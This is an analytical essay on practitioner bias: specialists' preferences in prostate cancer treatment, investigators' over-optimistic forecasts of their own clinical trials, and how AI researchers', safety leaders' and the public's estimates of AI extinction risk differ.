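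The British ProtecT trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning 1,643 men with localized cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which relied mainly on blood tests. The men had been diagnosed between 1999 and 2009. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports their outcomes after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) reports the side effects they described.

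| Outcome | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Developed metastases (cancer that had spread) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Leaked feces, by year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The trial supports neither specialty's belief that its own treatment saves more lives. Twelve men died of prostate cancer in the surgery group and 16 in the radiotherapy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result best fits the view of the radiation oncologists who told Fowler and colleagues that the two treatments were equally good, but too few men died in ProtecT to prove them right. Compared with monitoring, surgery might have cut the risk of dying of prostate cancer by as much as 69% or raised it by as much as 39%. About a quarter of the men assigned to surgery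 or radiotherapy began with something else, which would have made any real difference harder to see.

The trial does limit how large the benefit of immediate treatment could be. About 3% of the monitored men died of prostate cancer within 15 years, so preventing all of those deaths would have saved about 3 men in 100. The Canadian urologists who were sure surgery improves survival may be right, but for men like these the benefit over 15 years would have to be small. It could grow later, since both treatments halved the number of men with metastases. It could also be larger in men with high-risk cancers, who made up no more than about a tenth of the trial.

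The surveys by Fowler, by Kim and in Canada all came before ProtecT's ten-year results appeared in 2016, so they could not test whether doctors accept the results of such a trial. In 2010, Cooperberg could cite a careful but non-randomized study in which surgery patients did far better than radiotherapy patients, mostly among men with higher-risk cancers. Urologists therefore had some grounds for preferring surgery, but the evidence was inconclusive, and both specialties interpreted it in favor of their own treatment.

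The trial's result on leaking urine is much clearer. Surgery caused more of it than radiotherapy did, so the urologists in Kim and colleagues' survey were wrong and the radiation oncologists were right. The urologists' error is surprising, because leakage is such a common side effect of their own operation. Surgeons may also think that they personally do better than average. In *Urologists Self-Report Rates of Postprostatectomy Incontinence and Referral Patterns for Treatment* (Chen, Oscar and colleagues, 2025), 93 surgeons who perform prostatectomies put their own rates of leakage below the published ones. Some may have been right, because Chen and colleagues recruited through social media, alumni lists and word of mouth, and surgeons with good results may have been keener to answer.

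ProtecT is a less exact test of beliefs about surveillance. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of treatment for low-risk cancer, cautions that the trial's doctors did not use the MRI scans that now help select men for surveillance, and that more than a third of participants had intermediate- or high-risk cancers. With more careful selection, men under surveillance might do better than the trial's monitored group did.

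### Specialists who recommend surveillance

A specialist who recommends surveillance gives up a chance to provide treatment, at least for now. Many urologists recommend surveillance, which they would rarely do if they cared only about promoting surgery.

Xu, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low-risk prostate cancer*, surveyed 225 urologists and 95 radiation oncologists in Michigan and Georgia. Ninety-six percent of the urologists and 89% of the radiation oncologists said surveillance was effective. Urologists were more likely to recommend it, especially to patients who were less afraid that their cancer would progress. Yet they were also more likely to believe that treating low-risk cancer improves survival. A urologist can hold both views by thinking that surgery saves a few lives but that its side effects outweigh the benefit for most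 low-risk men.

The survey is weaker evidence against self-preference than it appears. Of the urologists surveyed, 99% said they provided surveillance themselves, so a urologist who recommends it keeps the patient, while one who recommends radiotherapy usually hands him over to another doctor. Only 36% of the doctors approached took part, and those who follow current guidelines may have been more willing to answer. In the recorded consultations, the two specialties recommended surveillance about equally often.

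Records from Ontario suggest that urologists, whatever they believed about surgery, were performing less of it on men who were unlikely to need it. Wallis and colleagues found that among low-risk men who saw only a urologist, the share who had neither surgery nor radiotherapy rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 92.8% by 2013. There was no clear trend among low-risk men who also saw a radiation oncologist.

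### Patients, training and choice of specialty

Specialists might favor their own treatment because of the patients they see, their training, their reasons for choosing the specialty, or how they earn money. Anyone weighing their advice would want to know which, because each cause suggests a different correction.

*Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* cites a study of 167 men by Sommers and colleagues, who concluded that the link between specialist and treatment probably reflects both the men's own preferences and the doctors' bias. But patients' preferences can't explain the survey results, because both specialties answered questions about the same imaginary men.

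Doctors' beliefs could still be influenced by their past patients, just as a pill can look effective when people take it for back pain that would have eased anyway. In every group in ProtecT, about 97% of the men had not died of prostate cancer after 15 years, so urologists and radiation oncologists will both see nearly all such patients survive the disease and can credit their own treatment. Radiation oncologists also see many of the patients whose surgery failed, because doctors often use radiotherapy when the cancer comes back after an operation.

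Familiarity with a procedure also seems to affect which treatment patients get within a single specialty. *Prostate Cancer Treatment Trends Show Urologists' Bias* (Clark, 2014) describes a study in which patients were more likely to have radiotherapy or cryotherapy (freezing the tumour) if the urologist who diagnosed them specialized in it. A doctor's age and period of training may matter too. In Xu and colleagues' survey, the odds that a doctor would recommend surveillance fell by 3% with each year in practice, or by nearly half over 20 years. Older doctors trained when immediate treatment was more usual, so this may reflect their training rather than their experience.

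A student who already favors surgery may be more likely to become a surgeon. If so, surgeons would favor surgery even if their training and income had no effect on their opinions. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people enter, stay in or speak for a group partly because of what they already believe. None of these surveys can distinguish it from the effect of training, because doctors answered them only after specializing. Researchers could separate the two by asking medical students to compare treatments before they choose a specialty and again ten years later.

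Whatever the cause, many specialists seem sincere. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier research in which urologists and radiation oncologists differed in the treatment they would choose for themselves, a choice that would earn them nothing. In *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?* (1990), Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock resurveyed 227 specialists who had said how they would want to be treated for various urologic cancers, after showing them a summary of everyone's answers that revealed major disagreement.

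Most of the specialists kept their original preference. Only 29% would have agreed to enter a trial that randomly assigned patients to one of the two most popular treatments, though 45% would have offered such a trial to their patients. Disagreement among equally qualified people is a reason to be less sure, but these doctors apparently gave it little weight. A patient therefore shouldn't assume that a confident urologist has taken radiation oncologists' views into account.

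### Payment

The best evidence on financial incentives comes from urologists who bought a share in radiotherapy equipment. US law generally bans self-referral, which means sending Medicare patients to a service in which the doctor or a relative has a financial interest. An exception allows urology practices to own machines for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), a precise form of external radiotherapy. By one estimate, a course of IMRT cost Medicare about $31,600 for men diagnosed in 2005, compared with about $17,000 for surgery or brachytherapy.

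The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined what happened when doctors started to self-refer. GAO's *Medicare* (2013) reports these shares of patients sent for IMRT:

| Doctors | Patients diagnosed in 2007 | Patients diagnosed in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009 | 37.0% | 54.2% |
| Did not self-refer | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Self-referred throughout | 55.7% | 52.9% |

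The first row compares the same doctors before and after, so their training and choice of specialty can't explain the increase. Patients' age, location and general health did not explain the difference between doctors who self-referred and those who didn't. In New York, where GAO had details of the cancers, the gap was widest for low-risk men, who have the least to gain from treatment.

Doctors who self-referred in 2009 also sent a smaller share of their patients for surgery, 13.1% compared with 18.0% among other doctors. Urologists usually prefer surgery, so this suggests that a financial interest can outweigh specialists' preference for the operation they perform.

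Self-referring doctors in practices made up mostly of urologists and cancer specialists sent 52% of their patients for IMRT. In large practices that own machines and employ many kinds of specialist, self-referring doctors sent only 36%, close to the 33% among doctors who did not self-refer. Supporters of self-referral say that it improves coordination between the doctors who diagnose and treat a patient, but if that were the main reason, IMRT should have been just as popular in the large mixed practices. The difference would make sense if a urologist in a large mixed practice gains less from each referral, though GAO did not measure what individual doctors earned.

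Jean Mitchell, a health economist at Georgetown University, found a similar pattern in a separate study. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the use of IMRT rose from 13.1% to 32.3% among urologists who acquired an ownership interest, and from 14.3% to 15.6% among those who did not. Mitchell did not assess whether the treatment was appropriate for each patient. According to Imaging Technology News (2013), an association of urologists called the data flawed. The radiation oncologists' professional society had paid for the study, so both its critics and its funder had a stake in the result. GAO's figures are more persuasive because its auditors had no specialty to defend.

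These studies measured what urologists did, and their beliefs may not have changed. Some may have come to think more highly of IMRT once they had a machine, while others may have thought the treatments about equal and chosen the one that paid more. Either could happen without dishonesty, since several treatments were acceptable for most of these men. *The immediate effects of private equity acquisition of urology practices* describes a pattern that is harder to defend, in which practices that owned radiation facilities treated more men in poor health, who were the least likely to benefit.

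GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring doctors to tell patients about a financial interest in IMRT. An experiment on a different kind of disclosure suggests that this might not make patients more skeptical. Men watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation. In one version, the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) reports that 66% of the men who heard the admission thought the surgeon was probably biased, compared with 40% of the others. Yet 74% of the men who heard it chose surgery, compared with 64% of those who didn't. The admission may have made the surgeon seem honest, so that men deferred to the surgeon despite recognizing the bias. Readers who learn that an AI researcher owns shares in an AI company could make the same mistake.

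### Differences between regions

The treatment a man receives also depends on where he lives. Health Imaging's *AIM* reports that treatment in Jang and colleagues' Medicare study varied by location as well as by specialist. Cooperberg cites research in which patients' cancer risk did not explain the wide differences between practices. In Xu and colleagues' survey, the odds that a doctor would recommend surveillance were 36% lower in Georgia than in Detroit.

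Suppose surgeons remove the prostate in 20% of men with localized cancer in one region and 40% in another, and the men in both regions are equally ill and have the same preferences about treatment. Something other than the patients' illness or preferences must then explain the difference, and at least one region is operating too often or too rarely.

The two rates can't show which rate is wrong, or whether surgeons in either region are too optimistic. Surgeons in both regions might expect the same results from the operation, but the second region might have fewer radiotherapy machines or pay more for surgery. To compare beliefs, researchers have to ask surgeons in both regions what they expect for identical patients. They also need a trial such as ProtecT to check whose expectations are too optimistic.

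## Researchers' forecasts of clinical trials

Researchers who plan a trial such as ProtecT have to guess its result years ahead. This guess resembles an AI developer's forecast of their own technology more closely than any other estimate medical researchers make. The researchers have put years into the project and know it better than outsiders do, but the result is uncertain. If they state a probability in advance, others can later score it against the result.

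### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, wrote to the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 newly registered trials. Only 740 of them, or 16.7%, replied. Each gave the probability that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish by the date on its registration record. By June 2019, outcomes were available for some of the trials:

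| | Main result | Recruitment | Finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast of success | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Actual rate of success | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score from always giving the usual success rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Investigators' c-statistic | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

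Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The usual success rates, taken from other trials, were 48.3% for results, 54.0% for recruitment and 27.3% for finishing on time.

Investigators were too optimistic about all three events, most of all timing. Psychologists call the common tendency to underestimate how long things take the planning fallacy. A trial that recruited 99 of 100 patients or finished a day late counted as a failure, but near misses are unlikely to explain all of the difference between 72% and 13%.

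The investigators had some ability to predict which trials would succeed. Of the trials they gave more than a 50% chance of a positive result, 56% had one, compared with about 26% of the others (calculated from the study's totals).

A listener who knew the size of the bias could therefore have learned something from the forecasts of results about whether the treatments would work. Subtracting the average excess of 16 percentage points from each forecast would have improved the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22, which is better than the score from giving every trial the usual success rate. A similar correction to the forecasts of timing would have improved their score from 0.52 to roughly 0.15, but giving every trial the usual 27.3% would have done as well, so the investigators knew almost nothing useful about when their trials would finish.

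More than a fifth of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive result. Such forecasts are hard to justify even for an excellent treatment, because researchers usually recruit only enough patients to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the benefit if the treatment works as well as they assume. This chance is called the trial's power. Benjamin and colleagues point out that an investigator running a trial with 80% power should rarely forecast more than an 80% chance of a positive result.

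The survey may understate investigators' optimism about results, because trials with positive results tend to report sooner and so were more likely to be included in the comparison. It may also overstate their optimism, because some investigators may have felt obliged to sound confident about their own project, and nobody rewarded them for accuracy. The low response rate is another weakness, although the investigators who replied were similar in most respects to a sample of those who didn't.

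### Experts forecasting other people's trials

Experts with no stake in a trial have been less hopeful, though not always more accurate. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2020) reports forecasts from 137 specialists in lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancers, who each judged five ongoing trials in their own specialty. On average they gave a trial a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials had one. But their forecasts barely distinguished successes from failures (a c-statistic of 0.52), and their average Brier score of 0.29 was worse than forecasting 50% every time. Combining the experts' forecasts for each trial improved the score to 0.25 but did not distinguish successes from failures any better.

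A later study, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023), found more skill. It collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukemia and lymphoma. Some were randomly assigned to practice first on five recently completed trials and learn how accurate they had been. The practice made little difference. The Brier score was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without it, and the c-statistics were 0.73 and 0.70. Both Brier scores were significantly better than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time.

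This is a better test of feedback than the earlier one with surgeons, which apparently had no comparison group. Still, an expert can't learn much from five trials. If an expert correctly gives each of five trials a 60% chance of success, two or fewer will succeed about one time in three, so a poor score could easily be bad luck. Longer training might work better.

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University who worked on several of these studies, gives a reason not to expect anyone to be very good at forecasting trials. In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, he explains that a randomized trial is ethical only if the expert community is uncertain which treatment is better, so researchers are not supposed to run the trials whose results would be easiest to predict. He also warns that the 137 oncologists' results might have been different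 if they had had better incentives for accuracy.

It is unclear whether outside experts are too pessimistic. McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018) mentions unpublished research, probably the study of the 137 oncologists, in which cancer experts were "if anything" too pessimistic about more than a dozen trials. If each of the three specialties had its own five trials, there were 15, of which six (40%) succeeded. The average forecast was 34%, so it would have been almost exactly right with one fewer success (33%). The specialists in Doussau and colleagues' study were well calibrated, with an average squared gap of only 0.01 between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Their average forecast was therefore at most about 12 percentage points too high or too low.

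Outsiders can also be far too hopeful. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers estimated the chance that other laboratories could repeat the findings of published cancer experiments. All five attempts failed. Yet of the forecasts about whether the repeat would be statistically significant, excluding those of exactly 50%, only 20% leaned towards failure. According to KCUR (2017), a public radio station in Kansas City, those who knew most about the field did somewhat worse than the rest. Because every attempt failed, though, any error in the forecasts was bound to look like optimism.

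Social science has a much larger collection of forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, and expertise in the field did not make them more accurate. So some of what looks like clinical investigators' attachment to their own treatments may be a general tendency to expect too much from research.

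### The missing comparison

Investigators' forecasts for their own trials were 16 points too high on average, and the 137 oncologists' forecasts for other people's trials were 6 points too low. The two groups judged different trials, so the 22-point gap may not be due only to the investigators' stake in the results. Nearly nine in ten of the investigators' trials with known results were about something other than cancer, and half had 67 patients or fewer. This variety may also partly explain the investigators' higher c-statistic, because a mixed collection of trials probably includes more easy cases than a set of randomized trials in one kind of cancer.

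*Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) comes closest to directly comparing the forecasts of coinvestigators and independent experts. In it, 71 neurology experts forecast the results of three large trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The two groups were about equally accurate, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the coinvestigators were no more optimistic about the treatment. The experts were generally overconfident. They gave ranges they thought had a 95% chance of containing the result, but only 44% of the experts gave a range that did. Three trials can't settle whether insiders are more optimistic, and a coinvestigator may have much less at stake than the person leading the trial.

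A proper test would ask investigators and independent experts about the same trials, at the same time and in confidence, and would give everyone the trial's protocol. Each investigator should also judge several trials run by colleagues, to distinguish general optimism from optimism about their own trials. The organizers would have to follow every trial to its end, including those whose results were never published. They would also need many trials, because even with 100, chance could easily move the success rate by ten percentage points either way.

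Part of the infrastructure for such a test already exists. *CT Open* (Sehgal, Rosin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that accepts anyone's predictions about trials whose results are still unknown and scores them after the results come out. The platform's main purpose is to advance research on AI forecasting, but investigators could use it too.

If investigators did turn out to be more hopeful than independent experts about the same trials, a selection effect might be the reason. *Sample size*, a 1995 guide to planning trials, observes that starting a trial takes so much effort that often only an enthusiast will do it. If ten researchers judge the same new drug honestly but with some error, the one with the most favorable estimate is the most likely to launch a trial, and that estimate is probably too high even if the ten are right on average. This could happen even if nobody's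 stake in the drug had influenced their judgment.

### The benefits that researchers assume

In every large trial's plan, researchers assume how large the treatment's benefit will be so that they can work out how many patients they need. This assumption looks like a forecast, and anyone can later compare it with the result. Cancer researchers usually express the benefit as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths (or relapses) on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means the death rate is a quarter lower on the new treatment, and 1 means there is no difference.

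Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, examined 359 cancer trials run by the US National Cancer Institute's cooperative groups, which are networks of hospitals. Only 17% of the trials found effects that matched the researchers' expectations. Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues (2018), in *'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, examined 130 later trials from the same program, published between 2007 and 2017. In 9.8% of them, the effect was at least as large as the one assumed in the protocol. About half would have met that mark if researchers had overestimated effects as often as they underestimated them.

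The difference was large enough to matter to patients. *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, an earlier version of the same study with fewer trials, found that the observed hazard ratio was typically 1.26 times the assumed one. At that ratio, a trial designed to detect a 25% reduction in the death rate would find a reduction of about 5%.

Zakeri and colleagues think that researchers have become more realistic, but they compare different kinds of trials. In their study, the observed hazard ratio was 1.07 times the assumed one among trials that found a significant benefit and 1.32 times among the rest. The figures they compare these with, 1.34 and 1.86 from Djulbegovic and colleagues' study, are for conclusive and inconclusive trials. Many of those conclusive trials can't have found a benefit, because about 70% of the comparisons were conclusive while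 only about a quarter of the trials favored the new treatment. The share of trials that reached the assumed effect fell from 17% to 9.8%, which doesn't suggest that forecasts became more realistic.

Trials in heart disease have the same problem. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 344 trials from three leading medical journals. In 82.1% of the 263 trials that tried to show that one treatment was better than another, researchers overestimated the effect. The median predicted reduction in risk was 28%, and the median actual reduction was 9%. Researchers also overestimated how many patients in the comparison group would have a heart attack or other bad outcome (a median of 11.0% predicted, against 9.0% actual). Primary care clinicians similarly overestimated how badly untreated patients would do.

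### Optimism or a shortage of patients

Researchers may not believe the effects they assume. Both errors in the heart trials make a trial seem to need fewer patients and less money than it does. By a standard formula, a trial with 80% power needs about 2,800 patients to detect a 28% reduction from a risk of 11%, but about 37,500 to detect a 9% reduction from a risk of 9%. A researcher who can find only 2,800 patients has a reason to write down whatever effect that number is enough to detect.

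*Are treatment effect assumptions in orthodontic studies overoptimistic?* raises this possibility, and Olivier and colleagues also list money and feasibility among the likely causes. Some researchers may instead write down the smallest benefit worth detecting, which is a judgment about what matters to patients rather than a prediction. Protocols rarely make clear which of the two the assumed effect represents. In the heart trials, 6.8% cited the smallest important benefit and 57.0% gave no justification for the assumed effect. Among Zakeri and colleagues' cancer trials, 64.6% gave no justification.

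The survey of 740 investigators asked them directly what they expected. If their trials had the usual power and they believed the effects their protocols assumed, they should have put the chance of a positive result at 80% or more. Their average forecast was 59.6%, so they apparently didn't take those assumptions at face value, and the assumptions probably make researchers look more optimistic than they are. But only 43.3% of the trials succeeded, so the investigators were still too optimistic even when they had no sample size to justify.

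The evidence on recruitment is mixed. If investigators had scaled their trials down to the number of patients they could realistically find, most should have met their targets, but only 42.7% of those in the survey did. The much larger heart trials typically recruited almost exactly the planned number of patients.

A financial stake does not seem to make the assumptions reliably worse. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, studied 50 trials that one Dutch ethics committee had approved, and in 80% of them the assumed effect was too large. In the 15 company-sponsored trials, however, the typical overestimate was small or absent. Companies may be able to afford larger trials, or may be more careful because a failed trial costs them money. Fifteen trials are too few to be sure that the difference is real, and Olivier and colleagues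 found overestimates in every subgroup they examined, including industry-sponsored trials.

### Whether a researcher's optimism does harm

In *The Research Optimist's Defense*, Benjamin and Kimmelman (2016) consider five arguments against worrying about unrealistic optimism among clinical researchers. They think each has some force, but none removes the moral concern when a whole research community is too optimistic. Most of the forecasting studies were published later, and they make some of the arguments look stronger than others.

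Several hundred forecasts are enough to assess optimism objectively, because good and bad luck largely cancel out across them. The argument that nobody can assess it objectively does hold for a single forecast, since a trial with an 80% chance of success can fail through bad luck.

It is also hard to know what researchers mean by a probability if they seldom use one. This objection has some support, since nearly all the investigators' answers were multiples of five and their most common forecast for the main result was exactly 50%, perhaps because they thought they were supposed to be uncertain. But the specialists in Doussau and colleagues' study gave well-calibrated probabilities without any training, so asking researchers for probabilities can work.

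Others argue that optimism is useful because most experiments fail, and a perfectly realistic researcher might never start one. A trial with a disappointing result also has value because, as Kimmelman told The ASCO Post, it spares later patients an ineffective drug. This defense is weaker for optimism about recruitment, because people who join a trial that enrolls too few patients to answer its question accept its risks for very little benefit.

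Researchers' optimism would matter less if ethics committees corrected it, but the Dutch committee mostly didn't. Its members commented on the sample size calculation in nine of the 50 trials, usually to point out errors or missing figures, and asked for a justification of the assumptions only three times. Their review reduced the overestimate in just one trial, by catching an arithmetic mistake.

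A funder can avoid being misled by an investigator's optimism without changing the investigator's mind, by planning around how often trials usually finish on time, whatever date the investigator gives. The failure of Doussau and colleagues' short training course fits the most pessimistic defense, that nothing can be done about optimism or its effects. Asking different people may not help much either. *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention* had five research nurses review trial protocols, and they correctly predicted the fate of only 6 of the 16 trials that ended early or never started, though the study is too small to prove much.

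## Surveys of how AI risk estimates vary with closeness to the technology

Researchers could check investigators' forecasts against the results of finished trials. Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk that way, but surveys can show whether people closer to AI think it is more or less dangerous. If AI developers were optimistic about what they build, staff at frontier companies should see less danger than academic AI researchers, who should probably see less than the public. That pattern wouldn't prove the developers wrong, since they might be less worried because they know more.

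People can also be close to AI in different ways. One researcher may train models full-time without having read anything about how they might escape human control, while another may study that danger full-time without ever having trained a large model.

### AI researchers and the public

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey of 4,260 researchers. The team, based at University College London (UCL), emailed authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organizations, so the results mostly reflect academic opinion. The team compared them with a 2023 survey of the British public:

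| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers worked in 92 countries, which makes the comparison imprecise, although those in the UK answered much like the rest.

Most of the gap seems to come from beliefs about benefits. When people picked harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. An AI researcher who is enthusiastic about the technology may therefore still think it is dangerous.

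In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found that academic AI experts thought possible AI developments more likely, more useful and less risky than the German public did. They asked 119 experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do in the next ten years, such as creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them on six-point scales.

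The experts also gave risk less weight when judging whether a development would be good or bad overall. For a typical member of the public, an extra point of risk lowered the overall rating half as much as an extra point of benefit raised it, compared with a third as much for a typical expert.

Knowing a lot about AI is a reason to trust someone's estimate of how likely a harm is, but hardly a reason to trust their view of how much harm is worth accepting. When UCL's researchers said that the benefits outweigh the risks, they were making both judgments at once. The ratings in the German study are also of limited use for questions about extinction, because Brauner and colleagues analyzed the risk to the respondent personally.

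### Researchers in firms and universities

The UCL team also found that researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This is consistent with practitioner optimism, but agreement with that statement is a poor measure of how much danger someone sees. A researcher could think the public worries too much about most things AI does and still fear superintelligence.

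An open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", gives a more direct comparison. Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia. Karanam did most of the classification of the answers.

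This is some evidence against the idea that working in industry makes researchers less worried about extinction. However, probably fewer than 900 of the answers came from people outside universities and research organizations, so the survey could have missed a gap of a percentage point or two. "Industry" also covers any company that employs AI researchers, and the team did not report separate results for frontier companies.

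The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories, with separate ones for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, more than any single category on the list. Merging categories would enlarge other worries too, since nearly 25% of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. And because respondents could name only one chief worry, this question can't be used to count researchers who take extinction seriously but worry more about something else.

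### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missile guidance systems. MacKenzie argued that the people who make a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they have seen tests go wrong and know which figures rest on guesswork. People one step away, such as managers who promote it or customers committed to it, see mostly finished results and are the most certain. People further away, who may distrust the whole organization or prefer a rival technology, are uncertain again. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

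If the trough exists for AI, a confident tone is a bad reason to defer to someone, because the most confident people will be those who work near the technology but don't make it. We can't infer from the trough whether the makers' own estimates are too high or too low.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that "there is more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology", but their published results don't show this. Testing the idea requires measuring how certain each person is, in at least three groups at different distances from AI development. The paper doesn't report how certain researchers at each distance were.

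The survey does show that researchers disagree. For instance, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. But a group can disagree without any of its members being uncertain, as when half are sure that AGI is coming and half are sure that it isn't.

The few figures on certainty suggest that researchers are surer than the public. Asked whether AI companies should need permission to train models on people's text and images, 25% of the UK public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. This is consistent with MacKenzie's idea, since the general public is more than one step away, but also with the simpler explanation that people have more opinions about subjects they know well.

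*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about whether AI will cause human extinction. Attendees' confidence in their own risk estimates rose by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little about the subject. This hints at how a trough might form, since an hour with a clear argument can evidently make newcomers much surer of themselves. However, the survey did not compare these newcomers with people who build AI.

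To test MacKenzie's claim properly, researchers could ask engineers at frontier companies, their managers and investors, and the public to forecast something measurable, such as how well next year's models will do on a particular benchmark. Each person would give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If the claim is right, the managers and investors would give the narrowest ranges, and a year later researchers could check whether that confidence was justified.

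### Estimates of extinction risk

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, the survey team asked for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

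These answers date from 2023. Grace and colleagues had run a similar survey a year earlier, and between the two surveys the researchers' combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their views on risk could have changed just as quickly since then.

In the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would not have been unusual among them, although he was considering only extinction within the next decade.

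Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to one of two versions of a question about when machines would outperform humans. Researchers who gave the probability that this would happen within a set number of years implied an even chance within 34 years, while those who gave the number of years until it reached a set probability implied an even chance within 17. Because the assignment was random, neither group was closer to the technology. A similar twofold gap between engineers and academics in two different surveys could therefore come entirely from how the questions were worded.

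O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts may not be skilled forecasters. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

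People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question combined two outcomes, so the median is not an estimate of extinction alone. One respondent, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

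The Harvard audience gave still higher estimates, with a median answer in the 40–60% band before the event. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind, and 13 were retired.

| Who answered | Connection to AI | Median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Publish AI research | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Work on the dangers | 25% |
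| 89 people at a Harvard event, March 2026 | Mostly outside AI research | 40–60% |

People's reasons for being in each group probably explain more of the differences in this table than their distance from the technology does, even though the groups further from building AI appear more worried about it. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the safety leaders had chosen careers in preventing catastrophe. The question put to the Harvard audience also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

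A survey that invites people at random can have a similar problem if those who reply have different opinions from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 they emailed.

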